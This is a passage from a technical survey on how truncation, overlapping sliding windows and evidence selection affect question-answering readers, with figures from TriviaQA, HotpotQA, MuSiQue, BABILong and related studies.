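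*TriviaQA* (2017), which introduced the dataset of that name, provides an early example. Its neural baseline, BiDAF, predates transformers and worked on single paragraphs, so the researchers kept only the first 800 words of each document. They also computed an oracle score, which counted a question as answerable if the correct answer appeared in those words. On the Wikipedia test set the oracle score was 82.8%, and BiDAF's exact match was 40.3%. Truncation therefore removed the answer to about 17% of the questions, and BiDAF failed on another 42% even though the answer was in its input. The researchers examined 100 wrong answers by hand and attributed 15 to an answer in the truncated text.

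Swayamdipta, Parikh and Kwiatkowski (2017), in *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades*, plotted the oracle score on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions against the length at which they cut the documents. Their lighter reader could take in up to 6,000 words. At that length the oracle score on the development set was 95%, even with answers limited to five words, compared with 82.6% for the 800-word cut. The reader's exact-match score on the test set was 51.6%. Some of its gain over BiDAF may come from its design, which also combines evidence from repeated mentions of the same answer.

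An oracle score based on the answer string overestimates how many questions remain answerable, because truncation can remove the evidence for an answer but leave the string. One TriviaQA question is "Which US artist married Lee Krasner in 1945?", and the answer is Jackson Pollock. In Krasner's Wikipedia article, the name Pollock first occurs shortly after token 952, in a sentence about her painting style, and the account of the marriage starts only after token 4,084. If the article were cut at 1,000 tokens, the question would count as answerable, but the remaining text would not mention the wedding.

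Truncation is a worse problem for multi-hop questions because usually only one of the supporting passages contains the answer. With shuffled HotpotQA passages and a 512-token limit, the passage with the answer remains whole in 30% of cases, but both supporting passages remain whole in only 6.7%. At 1,024 tokens, the figures are 60% and 33.3%. An oracle score based only on whether the answer string appears would therefore be at least 30% at 512 tokens and 60% at 1,024, or higher if a distractor contains the same string.

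A span reader's exact match cannot exceed the oracle score except on yes/no questions, but a generative reader can exceed it by answering from memory.

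## What losing evidence does to the answer

An oracle score measures how many questions stay answerable after truncation, but not how a reader handles the rest. A span reader or classifier must return an answer even when the text it needs is gone, and sometimes that answer is right. To measure the effect of losing evidence, researchers have to know which evidence each input lost. Several studies from 2026 controlled this directly.

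### One passage at a known position

Khan and Kevin T built documents in which they knew exactly which tokens held the decisive text. They placed each of 177 short labeled texts from five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a message or the urgency of a request, inside 1,800 tokens of office boilerplate. Most of these texts were 20 to 60 tokens long, and they started anywhere from token 0 to token 1,500. Khan and Kevin T then ran Laya with input limits of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, so the same document could lose its decisive text under one limit and keep it under another.

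When all the decisive text fell past the limit, the released version of Laya answered 26.4% of 1,770 requests correctly. Random guessing would score 27.0%, and always giving each question's most common label would score 35.6%. Laya scored below the second baseline because it defaulted to one answer whether or not that was the most common label. In documents with no evidence, it gave the same answer to the sentiment question 91% of the time, so its accuracy depended on how often that answer was right.

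The drop is easiest to see in a version that Khan and Kevin T fine-tuned on long documents. With a 512-token limit, it scored 75.1% when the decisive text started at token 400 and 27.7% when it started at token 500. At most 485 tokens of text fit beside the question, so a passage starting at token 500 is cut off entirely. The released version has a smaller drop because it does poorly on long documents even when nothing is missing. It scored 60.5% when the decisive text came first and 38.4% when 100 tokens of boilerplate came before it. Compared with training on short texts only, long-document training added 27.6 points when the evidence was visible and 0.1 points when it was missing.

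In another test, the token limit cut off part of the text that determined the answer. The table shows accuracy with a 512-token limit, grouped by the share of that text the model could read.

| Version | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 28% | 29% | 38% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned on long documents | 28% | 34% | 48% | 59% | 68% | 76% |

Half of a short message is often enough to judge its tone, so accuracy rises gradually as the model sees more of the text. A fragment of an encyclopedia paragraph is less dependable because it may leave out the one sentence needed to answer the question.

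The model's confidence was almost no help in detecting missing evidence. For the released version, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.57 whether the decisive text was visible or missing. Khan and Kevin T also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a request with missing evidence gets a lower confidence than one with visible evidence. The three versions of Laya scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 means that confidence is useless as a detector. If an engineer accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.9, the version trained on long documents would pass 59% of the requests with missing evidence, and 65% of those answers would be wrong. Among accepted answers with visible evidence, only 18% would be wrong, so a threshold that works well on short texts can fail on long ones.

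Each question needed only one passage, so this was not a multi-hop test. Khan and Kevin T came closest to one when they joined pairs of sentiment texts with different labels, 900 tokens apart. When the released version could read both texts, it followed the first in 71% of pairs and the second in 28%. With a 512-token limit, which removed the second text, it followed the first in 84% and the second in 9%. The documents were synthetic, and a language model wrote the labels. The position of the drop follows from the token limit and should hold for other models, but the size of the drop may differ.

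### One missing passage out of several

Liao and colleagues ran the multi-hop version of this experiment on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. They trained a separate copy of their 14-billion-parameter reader for each way of presenting the evidence, with 4,000 examples each, and tested the copies on the same 1,000 questions per dataset. A reader could lose evidence if the software cut tokens at the end of a long prompt or if a ranker left a passage out before the prompt was built.

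Truncation was uncommon with the full evidence set and a cap of 3,072 tokens: the software cut one HotpotQA prompt, two 2WikiMultihopQA prompts and 140 MuSiQue prompts. Of those 140, 91 still contained all the annotated supporting text, and the other 49, about 5% of the MuSiQue questions, had lost some of it. Liao and colleagues counted by exact text matching, which can miss a passage that is present but formatted differently. That error is probably small for MuSiQue, because the same matching found every supporting passage in all 300 prompts that had those passages at the front, where they could not be cut.

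Liao and colleagues then gave readers only the five passages that a ranker rated highest. These prompts averaged 624 to 700 tokens. None of the 300 they checked per dataset reached the cap, so any missing passage was one the ranker had not selected. The reader's input doesn't show whether evidence was truncated or never selected. Raising the token cap restores text that the software cut, but not passages that the ranker left out, and a truncation warning doesn't detect those omissions either. On MuSiQue, the ranker left out at least one supporting passage for 687 of the 1,000 questions, 14 times as many as lost text to the token cap.

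Complete-support recall measures this second kind of loss. Measures that give partial credit produce much higher scores. On MuSiQue, the five chosen passages included at least one supporting passage for 96.6% of questions and, on average, 65.1% of the supporting passages. They included every supporting passage for only 31.3% of questions.

The next table separates the questions by whether the five passages contained all the supporting evidence. The last column compares, on the same questions, the five-passage reader's F1 with that of a reader trained and tested on the full evidence set.

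| Dataset | Support in the five passages | Questions | F1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | complete | 948 | +0.002 |
| HotpotQA | incomplete | 52 | −0.408 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | complete | 597 | +0.014 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | incomplete | 403 | −0.280 |
| MuSiQue | complete | 313 | +0.065 |
| MuSiQue | incomplete | 687 | −0.222 |

When all the supporting passages were kept, dropping the others did no harm, and on MuSiQue it helped. This is plausible because 15 of the 20 passages were dropped and most of those were distractors. When a supporting passage was missing, F1 fell by 0.22 to 0.41. Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same pattern, with changes of +0.016 to +0.068 for complete support and −0.113 to −0.269 for incomplete support.

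The two groups might differ in other ways. For example, a ranker may miss passages mainly on questions that are hard anyway, although comparing two readers on the same questions removes part of that problem. To test the effect more directly, Liao and colleagues kept each trained five-passage reader fixed and edited its input. When a question's support was incomplete, they replaced distractors with the missing passages. When it was complete, they replaced one supporting passage with a distractor of similar length. The reader still received five passages, so little changed except the support.

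| Dataset | F1 with support missing | F1 after restoring it | Fall in F1 after deleting one supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.390 | 0.804 | 0.269 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.505 | 0.792 | 0.406 |
| MuSiQue | 0.326 | 0.610 | 0.337 |

Restoring the missing passages recovered most of the lost score without retraining. This recovery is strong evidence that their absence caused the loss, and is hard to explain by question difficulty alone.

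### Why one missing hop can cost as much as all of them

The facts in a chain are only useful together. In the Quality Cafe question, if truncation removes the passage about *Old School*, a span reader has no director's name to mark and is no better off than with an empty input. If it removes the diner's passage instead, the reader still has Todd Phillips's name but nothing that connects his film to the diner.

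In Liao and colleagues' HotpotQA results, giving the reader one of the two supporting passages provided roughly a fifth of the benefit of giving it both. The ranker found at least one supporting passage for 99.9% of questions, so nearly all of the 52 questions with incomplete support had exactly one. The reader scored 0.390 on those questions and 0.804 when it had both passages, while a reader trained on questions alone scored 0.280. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 52 questions with incomplete support, and the question-only reader had less training and a different set of test questions.

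The deletion test gives a milder result for HotpotQA. The five-passage reader averaged about 0.77, so a fall of 0.269 leaves roughly 0.5. The 52 questions are probably unusual, because even a ranker trained on HotpotQA had failed on them. On a more typical HotpotQA question, a reader with one supporting passage has a fair chance of guessing the answer.

### Shortcuts and remembered answers

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how often HotpotQA permits such guesses in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. They trained a BERT reader that considered each paragraph separately, and it scored 67 F1, close to the best multi-hop models of the time. People also answered over 80% of the questions correctly when they weren't given all the paragraphs that the intended reasoning requires. Min and colleagues explain that some questions ask for a specific type of thing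 and some mention redundant facts. The question about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel is an example of the first, since only one person in its paragraphs fits the description.

Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, found a similar pattern in the structure of the dataset. They linked sentences that shared a name or a paragraph, then searched for the shortest chain from the question to a sentence containing the answer. These chains averaged 1.6 sentences, while annotators had marked an average of 2.4 as supporting facts. Many chains must therefore have been a single sentence, which contains the answer string and a name from the question but may not be enough to justify the answer. Chen and colleagues cite Min and colleagues' work and an earlier paper by Chen and Durrett as evidence that high-scoring models may not be doing the reasoning the datasets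 were meant to test.

These findings don't show that a reader can do without the second passage. Min and colleagues' reader read every paragraph, one at a time, so its 67 F1 doesn't estimate what a reader would score after truncation. Liao and colleagues' reader was much stronger, yet deleting one passage lowered its score by 0.269 on HotpotQA. The drop was larger on MuSiQue, at 0.337, even though the reader's scores there were lower to begin with. This is what one would expect if MuSiQue's filtering removed many of the shortcuts.

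Readers can also answer questions without any evidence. Liao and colleagues compared readers trained on questions alone with readers trained on the full evidence set, using 2,000 examples for each.

| Dataset | F1 with no evidence | F1 with the full evidence set | F1 after removing the supporting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.280 | 0.748 | 0.244 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.315 | 0.694 | 0.296 |
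| MuSiQue | 0.144 | 0.562 | 0.093 |

The last column shows full-evidence readers trained on 4,000 examples. After training, Liao and colleagues edited the readers' inputs so that mostly distractors remained. These readers did slightly worse than the ones with no passages, perhaps because distractors offer plausible wrong answers. Removing the same total length of distractors instead changed F1 by at most 0.063, and usually raised it. The large falls therefore come from losing the supporting evidence, not from a shorter or altered input.

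Some of the no-evidence score is probably memory, but some is luck. On the 2WikiMultihopQA question of which film came out earlier, *Moscow Chill* or *Khote Sikkey*, a reader that guesses is right half the time. Memory can also replace a single lost hop. In the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, if the truncated input still includes his death in Belfast, a large model doesn't need a passage to place Belfast in Northern Ireland or to name the currency. A model that has to find all three facts in the text would fail on the same input.

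### How averages hide the loss

Averages also hide evidence loss when it affects few questions. On HotpotQA, the five-passage reader scored 0.408 lower than with the full evidence set on the 52 questions with incomplete support, but only 0.019 lower on average over all 1,000 questions. When Liao and colleagues trained the full-evidence reader three times with different random seeds, its HotpotQA score ranged from 0.779 to 0.791, so a severe failure on one question in 20 is hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. On MuSiQue, the overall fall of 0.132 combines a gain of 0.065 on the 31% of questions with complete support and a loss of 0.222 on the other 69%.

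A reader can still earn a respectable F1 score after very heavy truncation. With shuffled HotpotQA passages and a 512-token limit, both supporting passages survive for 6.7% of questions, exactly one for 46.7% and neither for 46.7%. A reader that scores 0.78 with both, 0.39 to 0.5 with one and 0.24 with neither, in line with Liao and colleagues' results, would average between 0.35 and 0.40. That is about half its score with both passages, even though it would have complete evidence for only one question in 15. This estimate is rough because no one ran that reader at 512 tokens, but it shows why F1 is hard to interpret without complete-support recall.

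### Deleting the same amount of text with and without the evidence

When a shorter input lowers a reader's score, the cause could be the length itself or the loss of evidence in the deleted text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) separated these causes by shortening the same inputs with two methods, one that deleted the middle regardless of content and one that deleted only text the answer did not depend on. Arjmandi kept 75%, 50% or 25% of each input and tested three Claude models and GPT-5.5.

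The main tests were BABILong and GraphWalks. BABILong scatters short statements about people, places and objects through old books, and answering its questions requires one or more of those statements. GraphWalks provides a long list of connections between points, and the model must identify which points can be reached from a given start. The table gives the share of 240 BABILong questions that each model answered correctly.

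| Model | Full input | 25% kept, middle deleted | 25% kept, evidence spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

Deleting the middle lowered every model's score, and the best models lost the most because they started with the highest scores. Keeping the evidence prevented this loss, and the two weaker models improved, presumably because they had less irrelevant text to search. The small gains for Opus and GPT-5.5 mean little, since scores for the full inputs differed by up to 0.012 between the two runs. On GraphWalks, deleting the middle lowered scores by 0.35 to 0.43. Deletions that kept the evidence changed scores by between −0.04 and +0.08, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

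Arjmandi also found that deleting the middle of each BABILong input to keep a quarter of the text preserved all the relevant statements in only 0.8% of inputs. That count includes statements that a particular question may not need, so more than 0.8% of the questions were still answerable. This, along with lucky guesses, helps explain how GPT-5.5 got 31% right.

The comparison has some weaknesses. One of BABILong's four length settings contains no book prose, so the evidence-sparing method had nothing to delete there, and the two methods shortened those inputs by different amounts. The tasks are synthetic, and the typical inputs were long, at about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks. The evidence-sparing method also works only when the tester already knows which sentences matter, so its scores are closer to an upper limit for systems that select evidence than to a prediction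 of how they will perform.

### When truncation costs little

Truncation does not lower accuracy if it removes only text that the reader does not need. Khan and Kevin T placed the decisive text 100 tokens from the start of a document and lengthened the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens, with a 512-token limit. The software dropped up to 1,600 tokens, but the version trained on long documents stayed at 67% accuracy.

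In a better-known case, a truncating model beat one that could read more. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) contains more than 1.4 million pairs of texts, and a model has to decide whether the second text follows from the first, which is often a news article. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the published test F1 scores, which measure how well a model identifies the pairs in which the second text does follow. RoBERTa-large, which truncates at 512 tokens, scored 0.613, and Longformer-base, which accepts much longer inputs, scored 0.444. Random guessing scores about 0.20. The comparison is not a fair test of input length, because RoBERTa-large is a much bigger network than Longformer-base.

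*The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (2022) offers a cleaner comparison because it reports one model at three input lengths. RoBERTa scored 0.490 with 128 tokens, 0.478 with 256 and 0.460 with 512, so giving it more of the document did not help. The software kept the second text whole and cut only the document. Schuster and colleagues put the average length of the second text at 99 tokens, which leaves about 25 of the 128 tokens for the document. RoBERTa did best when it could read almost none of the document, so it was probably relying largely on clues in the second text, similar to the shortcuts in HotpotQA. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much truncation lowers scores when a model needs the document.

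Truncation does hurt on DocNLI when the second text is short and specific. Schuster and colleagues looked at pairs with a second text of at most 20 tokens and a document of more than 512. Their model, trained on pairs of short texts, scored 0.21 when it read the truncated document in one pass. It scored 0.41 when it compared the second text with each sentence of the whole document separately and took the strongest match. This approach can work because a single sentence is often enough to settle the question, which is not true of most multi-hop questions.

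Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, argues that truncation does not explain why models do worse on questions that require more reasoning steps. The study used 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' records, sorted by the number of steps they required, from one to four. Basu limited each record to 8,000 characters, or at most about 2,000 tokens, which truncated about 95% of the records at every step count. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 30.6% on one-step questions to 17.6% on four-step questions, GPT-4o's from 37.8% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.4's from 37.8% to 23.5%.

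Questions truncated at the same rate can still lose different amounts of evidence, however. A question that draws on four parts of a record is more likely to lose some of its evidence than a question that draws on one, which is also why four-hop MuSiQue questions are the most exposed. Basu looked for words from the clinicians' reference answers in the text that remained after truncation. At least one such word was present for 79% of the one-step questions and 93% to 95% of the others, but one matching word is weak evidence that a question is answerable. Under a stricter test that required 30% of the words, 39% of the four-step questions passed, compared with 44% to 52% of the others, although the differences were not statistically significant.

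In the more persuasive test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four times as much of each record. Its accuracy fell from 17.6% to 14.7% on four-step questions and stayed at 30.6% on one-step questions. If truncation were the main problem, more text should have helped, though even 32,000 characters may leave out much of a long hospital record. With the shorter records, Sonnet gave no usable answer to 52% of the one-step questions and 73% of the four-step ones, which could be because the evidence was missing or because the model could not combine the evidence it had. A test like Liao and colleagues' could distinguish these explanations, but clinicians would have to mark which entries in each record are needed to answer each question.

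## Reading the evidence in overlapping windows

A 512-token reader can cover 1,450 tokens of evidence in several passes. The sliding-window method splits the evidence into overlapping slices that each fit the input limit, runs the reader on the question with each slice, and returns the best answer from all the runs. Unlike truncation, this drops no evidence. It works well when a single passage is enough to answer the question, but the passages needed for a multi-hop question may fall into different slices, in which case the reader never processes them together.

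### The algorithm

Google (2018) included a sliding window in its code for running BERT on SQuAD. The method has four steps:

1. Work out *w*, the room for evidence in each slice, in the same way as for truncation.
2. Take the first *w* evidence tokens as the first slice. Start each further slice *s* tokens later than the one before, where *s* is the stride, and stop once a slice reaches the end of the evidence.
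3. Put the question in front of every slice and run the reader on each slice separately, scoring every token as a possible start and end of the answer.
4. Merge candidate answers that come from more than one slice, and return the one with the highest score.

If the evidence has *N* tokens and *N* is larger than *w*, the number of slices is

$$1 + \left\lceil \frac{N - w}{s} \right\rceil$$

Ten HotpotQA passages of 145 tokens each total 1,450 tokens. If each slice holds up to 482 tokens and the stride is 128, the formula gives 1 + ⌈(1,450 − 482)/128⌉ = 9 slices. They start at tokens 0, 128, 256 and so on up to 1,024, and the last has only 426 tokens.

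The reader processes 4,282 evidence tokens in those nine slices, about three times as many as the evidence contains. It computes about 2.3 million attention scores per head and layer, slightly more than the 2.2 million needed to read everything at once, so with this much overlap the method saves no computation at this length. It does save memory, because the software can process one slice at a time. No token needs a position beyond 512.

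Slices overlap because a boundary can split an answer or separate it from the words that explain it. In *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension*, Gong, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured how an answer's position in the slice affected BERT-Large on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. F1 was highest when the answer was in the middle of the slice and fell as it moved away, even at distances where 99% of answers were still completely inside the slice. Once the answer was 96 tokens from the middle, more than half of the predicted answers were incomplete.

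Overlap also produces duplicate scores, since most tokens in the example above are in three or four slices. Google's code keeps the score from the slice where the token has the most context on its shorter side. Token 500, for example, is in the slices that start at 128, 256 and 384. It has only 109 tokens after it in the first of these and 116 before it in the last, but at least 237 on each side in the middle one, so the code keeps the score from the middle slice.

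Many training windows do not contain the answer. For these, Google's code trains the reader to mark the opening marker as both the start and end of the answer, to signal that the answer is not in that window. The code splits long evidence into overlapping windows, but it truncates any question longer than 64 tokens.

Some software uses "stride" for the overlap instead of the step. *Question answering*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, defines the stride as the number of tokens that successive slices share. The *transformer squad* documentation page for AllenNLP, a library for language research, uses the same definition and traces the name to the original Hugging Face code. Under that definition, with a stride of 128, each slice starts 354 tokens after the previous one, and the 1,450-token example needs four slices instead of nine. The settings are easy to confuse because both Google's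 script and the Hugging Face course use a 384-token limit and a stride of 128. With a 20-token question, neighboring slices share 233 tokens in Google's version and 128 in Hugging Face's.

### Comparing answers from different slices

The last step of the algorithm assumes that a high score in one slice means the same as a high score in another. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, explain why this is often false. A span reader turns a slice's scores into probabilities with a softmax, and adding the same number to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. Suppose three tokens in one slice score 5, 2 and 1, and three in another score 3, 0 and −1. The best token has a probability of 0.94 in both. Training on one slice at a time therefore doesn't teach the reader how high a slice's scores should be overall.

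Clark and Gardner also suspected that training a reader only on paragraphs that contain the answer makes it overconfident, because it can often succeed by picking any phrase of the right type. For the question "Who was Warsz?", their reader gave the correct word, "nobleman", a lower score than "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", which it found in a different paragraph, about people born in Warsaw.

They compared several remedies, and the best was shared normalization, which applies one softmax to all the slices of a text. The probability that the answer starts at token *a* of slice *k* becomes

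$$p_{a,k} = \frac{e^{s_{a,k}}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} e^{s_{i,j}}}$$

where the sums run over every token *i* of every slice *j*, and *s* is now the score of a token. The end of the answer has its own version of the formula. In the example, the best token of the higher-scoring slice now gets 0.82 and the best token of the other gets 0.11. To raise the probability of the correct token, training has to lower the scores in slices without the answer.

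This approach requires holding several slices of the same text in memory together during training. Clark and Gardner limited the memory needed by sampling two paragraphs at a time. Training on all the slices at once takes memory in proportion to the text's length, and Ding and colleagues found that a 2,500-token text was too long to train BERT-Large this way on an 11 GB GPU.

Clark and Gardner tested their method on a recurrent network with attention, not a transformer. They joined all the paragraphs of each SQuAD article and gave the reader more and more of them. The ordinary reader's F1 began to fall after two paragraphs. With shared normalization, F1 reached 72.4 at 15 paragraphs and did not fall as the number grew. On the standard task, where the reader receives the right paragraph, F1 was slightly lower with shared normalization (80.2) than for the ordinary reader (80.8).

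*Multi-passage BERT* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2019) applied the same formula to BERT and called it global normalization. Ordinary BERT also lost F1 as it read more passages, while the normalized version improved up to about ten passages and then leveled off. The table compares the two versions on four datasets that require finding the answer among many retrieved passages. In both, a second BERT scores each passage, and the reader multiplies that score by the start and end probabilities.

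| Dataset | F1, passages normalized separately | F1, all passages normalized together |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar-T | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| SearchQA | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| OpenSQuAD | 52.5 | 59.0 |

Wang and colleagues also tested overlap alone on the validation questions of OpenSQuAD, which uses SQuAD questions with all of Wikipedia as the source. Starting a new 100-word passage every 50 words, instead of every 100, raised F1 from 45.7 to 49.8.

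More overlap does not always help. Gong and colleagues ran an ordinary BERT-Large on QuAC, another set of conversational questions, with strides from 16 to 128 tokens. The reader trained with a stride of 128 scored 61.2 when it also answered with that stride and 60.8 with a stride of 16. Smaller strides produce more slices and therefore more wrong candidates, and a reader that cannot compare slices gains little from the extra context. Slicing can also fail much more badly outside the benchmarks. *Techniques to Improve Q&A Accuracy with Transformer-based Models on Large Complex Documents* (Liao, Maniar and colleagues, 2020) reports an F1 below 10 when BERT read whole banking regulations in slices, against 45 to 62 when a person chose the right paragraph.

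### When two facts share a slice

Shared normalization makes scores comparable across slices but does not let the reader combine evidence from them. Attention connects only tokens in the same input, so a fact in one slice cannot affect how the reader interprets another. The reader may therefore fail on a multi-hop question if no single slice holds all the supporting facts.

Consider the shortest stretch of evidence that contains both facts of a two-hop question. In the worst case, it begins one token before the start of a new slice. The new slice then misses its first token, and the previous slice has already used *s* − 1 of its *w* tokens before the stretch begins. Both facts are therefore sure to share a slice only if the stretch is at most

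$$w - s + 1$$

tokens long. With *w* = 482 and *s* = 128, that is 355 tokens. A stretch of 356 to 482 tokens fits only if it happens to begin in the right place, and a 419-token stretch does so for half of the possible starting points. A longer stretch never fits. A stride of one token would raise the guaranteed length to 482, but no stride can raise it further.

Ding and colleagues use the Quality Cafe question as an example that sliding windows cannot solve, because its two key sentences are too far apart to fit in one window. A reader might still answer "Todd Phillips" because the question asks for the director of a 2003 film, but it would have no basis for choosing him over the director of any other 2003 film in the evidence.

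The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for HotpotQA as a whole. With ten shuffled passages of 145 tokens each, the two supporting passages can occupy 45 equally likely pairs of positions. The table shows the share of these pairs for which at least one slice contains both passages in full, for a 512-token reader with room for 482 evidence tokens.

| Method | Runs of the reader | Both passages in one input |
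|---|---|---|
| Truncation, cutting the end | 1 | 6.7% |
| Slices without overlap | 4 | 11.1% |
| Stride of 354 (128 tokens shared) | 4 | 17.8% |
| Stride of 128 | 9 | 26.7% |
| Stride of 1 | 969 | 37.8% |

Nine slices are four times as likely as truncation to put both passages in the same slice, but they still fail for almost three questions in four. A 1,024-token reader with a stride of 128 would need only five slices and would have both passages in one slice in 77.8% of cases. As with truncation, these figures count a split passage as lost.

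Sliced readers still score fairly well on HotpotQA. Ding and colleagues list seven BERT systems that read the paragraphs of the distractor setting in slices and combine the results with an extra network. These systems' answer F1 ranges from 69.0 to 76.4, compared with 59.0 for the original HotpotQA baseline. The shortcuts that Min and colleagues found probably explain some of that success.

### Two slices of 512 tokens or one input of 1,024

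Ye and colleagues compared BERT with a version that accepts 1,024 tokens. They made the longer version by copying BERT's 512 position vectors to cover the next 512 positions and training for another 22,000 steps on Wikipedia. Both models then answered questions from the same text, limited to 1,024 tokens. The longer model read it in one pass, while the ordinary BERT read it in two parts with shared normalization.

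| Dataset | F1, two parts | F1, one pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, full wiki | 57.33 | 65.45 | 8.12 |
| TriviaQA | 68.75 | 69.69 | 0.94 |

Both models had the same evidence, so truncation cannot explain the gain on HotpotQA. The most likely cause is that tokens in the two halves can attend to each other in a single pass. That would help when the supporting passages are in different halves, but much less on TriviaQA, where a short passage is often enough. The single pass took only about a tenth more computation than processing the halves separately.

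Only the longer model had the extra training, which complicates this explanation. That training is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the evidence for both datasets comes from Wikipedia and the training should help on TriviaQA too. The datasets also differ in more than the number of hops. BERT scored lower on HotpotQA, which left more room for improvement, and the results do not separate bridge questions from comparison questions.

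The result may understate the problem for shuffled evidence, because Ye and colleagues joined the HotpotQA passages in reranked order. If the reranker put both supporting passages near the top, they were often in the same half, so even the sliced reader could process them together. The experiment also doesn't cover evidence beyond 1,024 tokens, although the full set of retrieved passages averaged 1,988.

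### Passing information between slices

Some methods keep the slices but carry information between them. *RoR*, short for "read over read" (Zhao, Bao and colleagues, 2021), uses two readers. The first proposes up to five answers per slice. RoR then merges overlapping proposals and joins them into a much shorter document. For TriviaQA, where answers are often bare names, it uses the whole sentences around the proposed answers. The second reader reads this document all at once and proposes its own answers. The longest condensed document on TriviaQA was 471 tokens, so they all fit in the reader's window.

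The final choice combines the proposals from both passes. Each candidate *x* receives a vote, which is its average word-overlap F1 with all the other candidates, and the software ranks candidates by

$$\text{score}(x) = \gamma\, S(x) + (1 - \gamma)\, \text{Vote}(x)$$

where *S* is the reader's own score and γ is 0.5. An answer that appears in similar wording in several places therefore gains an advantage.

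On TriviaQA, the method raised F1 from 68.4 to 70.3 for BERT, from 70.6 to 72.9 for ELECTRA (a later model of the same kind), and from 77.8 to 80.0 for Longformer. Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens, but the TriviaQA inputs averaged more than 11,000, so they still had to be sliced. On QuAC, Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The second reader raised F1 by 0.7 and the vote by 0.6, so only part of the gain comes from reading distant sentences together.

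The condensed document could bring together two facts that were thousands of tokens apart, but only if the first reader, which considers one slice at a time, proposes an answer in each of the sentences that contain them. The Quality Cafe question calls for a director, and the sentence about the diner names only films. That sentence would be kept only if one of those films were among the reader's five best answers for its slice. Neither TriviaQA nor QuAC tests this directly, since neither is a multi-hop benchmark.

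Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reader to choose where its next slice begins, with higher rewards for moves that led it to the correct answer. The reader starts at the beginning of the text and picks each move from a short list, such as 16 tokens back or 16, 32, 64 or 128 forward. In one CoQA example, the answer was near the right edge of the first slice. The reader moved 128 tokens forward, which left the answer near the left edge, and then 16 tokens back.

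The reader also keeps a memory of the slices it has read. BERT produces a vector that summarizes slice *c*, and the network mixes it with the memory from the previous slice:

$$\tilde{v}_c = \alpha v_c + \beta \tilde{v}_{c-1}$$

The weights α and β depend on the two vectors and add up to 1. From the result, the network estimates the probability that the slice contains the answer, and it multiplies the start and end probabilities by that estimate. The memory therefore affects how much each slice's answers count and where the network moves next.

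The gains were large when slices were short. On QuAC, with 192-token inputs, this version scored 51.6 against 34.5 for ordinary slicing, and a variant with a more elaborate memory scored 53.9. With 512-token inputs, this version's lead shrank to 62.0 against 61.5, partly because most QuAC documents fit in one input. On TriviaQA, whose documents are longer, F1 rose from 61.3 to 62.9. The reader processed at most three slices (1,536 tokens) of TriviaQA documents that averaged about 2,600 tokens, so it could still miss the evidence entirely.

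The memory is also too limited to connect two hops reliably. It is a single vector per slice, and the formula that scores tokens as the start or end of an answer does not use it. After reading about the diner, the network could give more weight to a later slice about *Old School*, but within that slice it would score "Todd Phillips" exactly as if it had never read about the diner.

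## Selecting evidence before reading

A 512-token reader has room for about 482 tokens of evidence, and the two supporting passages of a typical HotpotQA question take up about 290. The eight distractor passages push the evidence past the limit. If software can find the right two passages, the reader can process them together in one pass, which overlapping windows often don't allow.

Selection is a budget problem. From a set *C* of candidate passages or sentences, the software chooses a subset *S* that is as useful as possible to the reader and whose total length stays within the budget *B*:

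$$\max_{S \subseteq C} V(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in S} \text{len}(c) \le B$$

The hard part is defining the usefulness function *V*. The simplest choice is to add up separate scores for each candidate, then fill the budget from the top of the list. In a multi-hop question, however, the value of one passage depends on the others. The passage about *Old School* matters only because the diner's passage names that film. Selectors differ mainly in whether they account for this dependence.

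### Scoring each sentence separately

Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, built a selector called Quark that scores the sentences in each paragraph without reading the other paragraphs. By their count, the ten paragraphs given with a HotpotQA question together average 41.4 sentences and 1,106 tokens. For each sentence, BERT-Large reads the question and the sentence's whole paragraph, with the sentence marked, and estimates whether the sentence is supporting evidence.

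Quark then adds sentences to the reader's input in order of score until the question and evidence fill 508 word pieces (BERT's tokens). The last four positions hold a separator and the words "yes", "no" and "noans", which the reader can mark as its answer. A sentence taken out of its paragraph may begin with "He" or "The film" without saying who or which film is meant, so Quark also includes the title and opening sentence of every paragraph it draws on.

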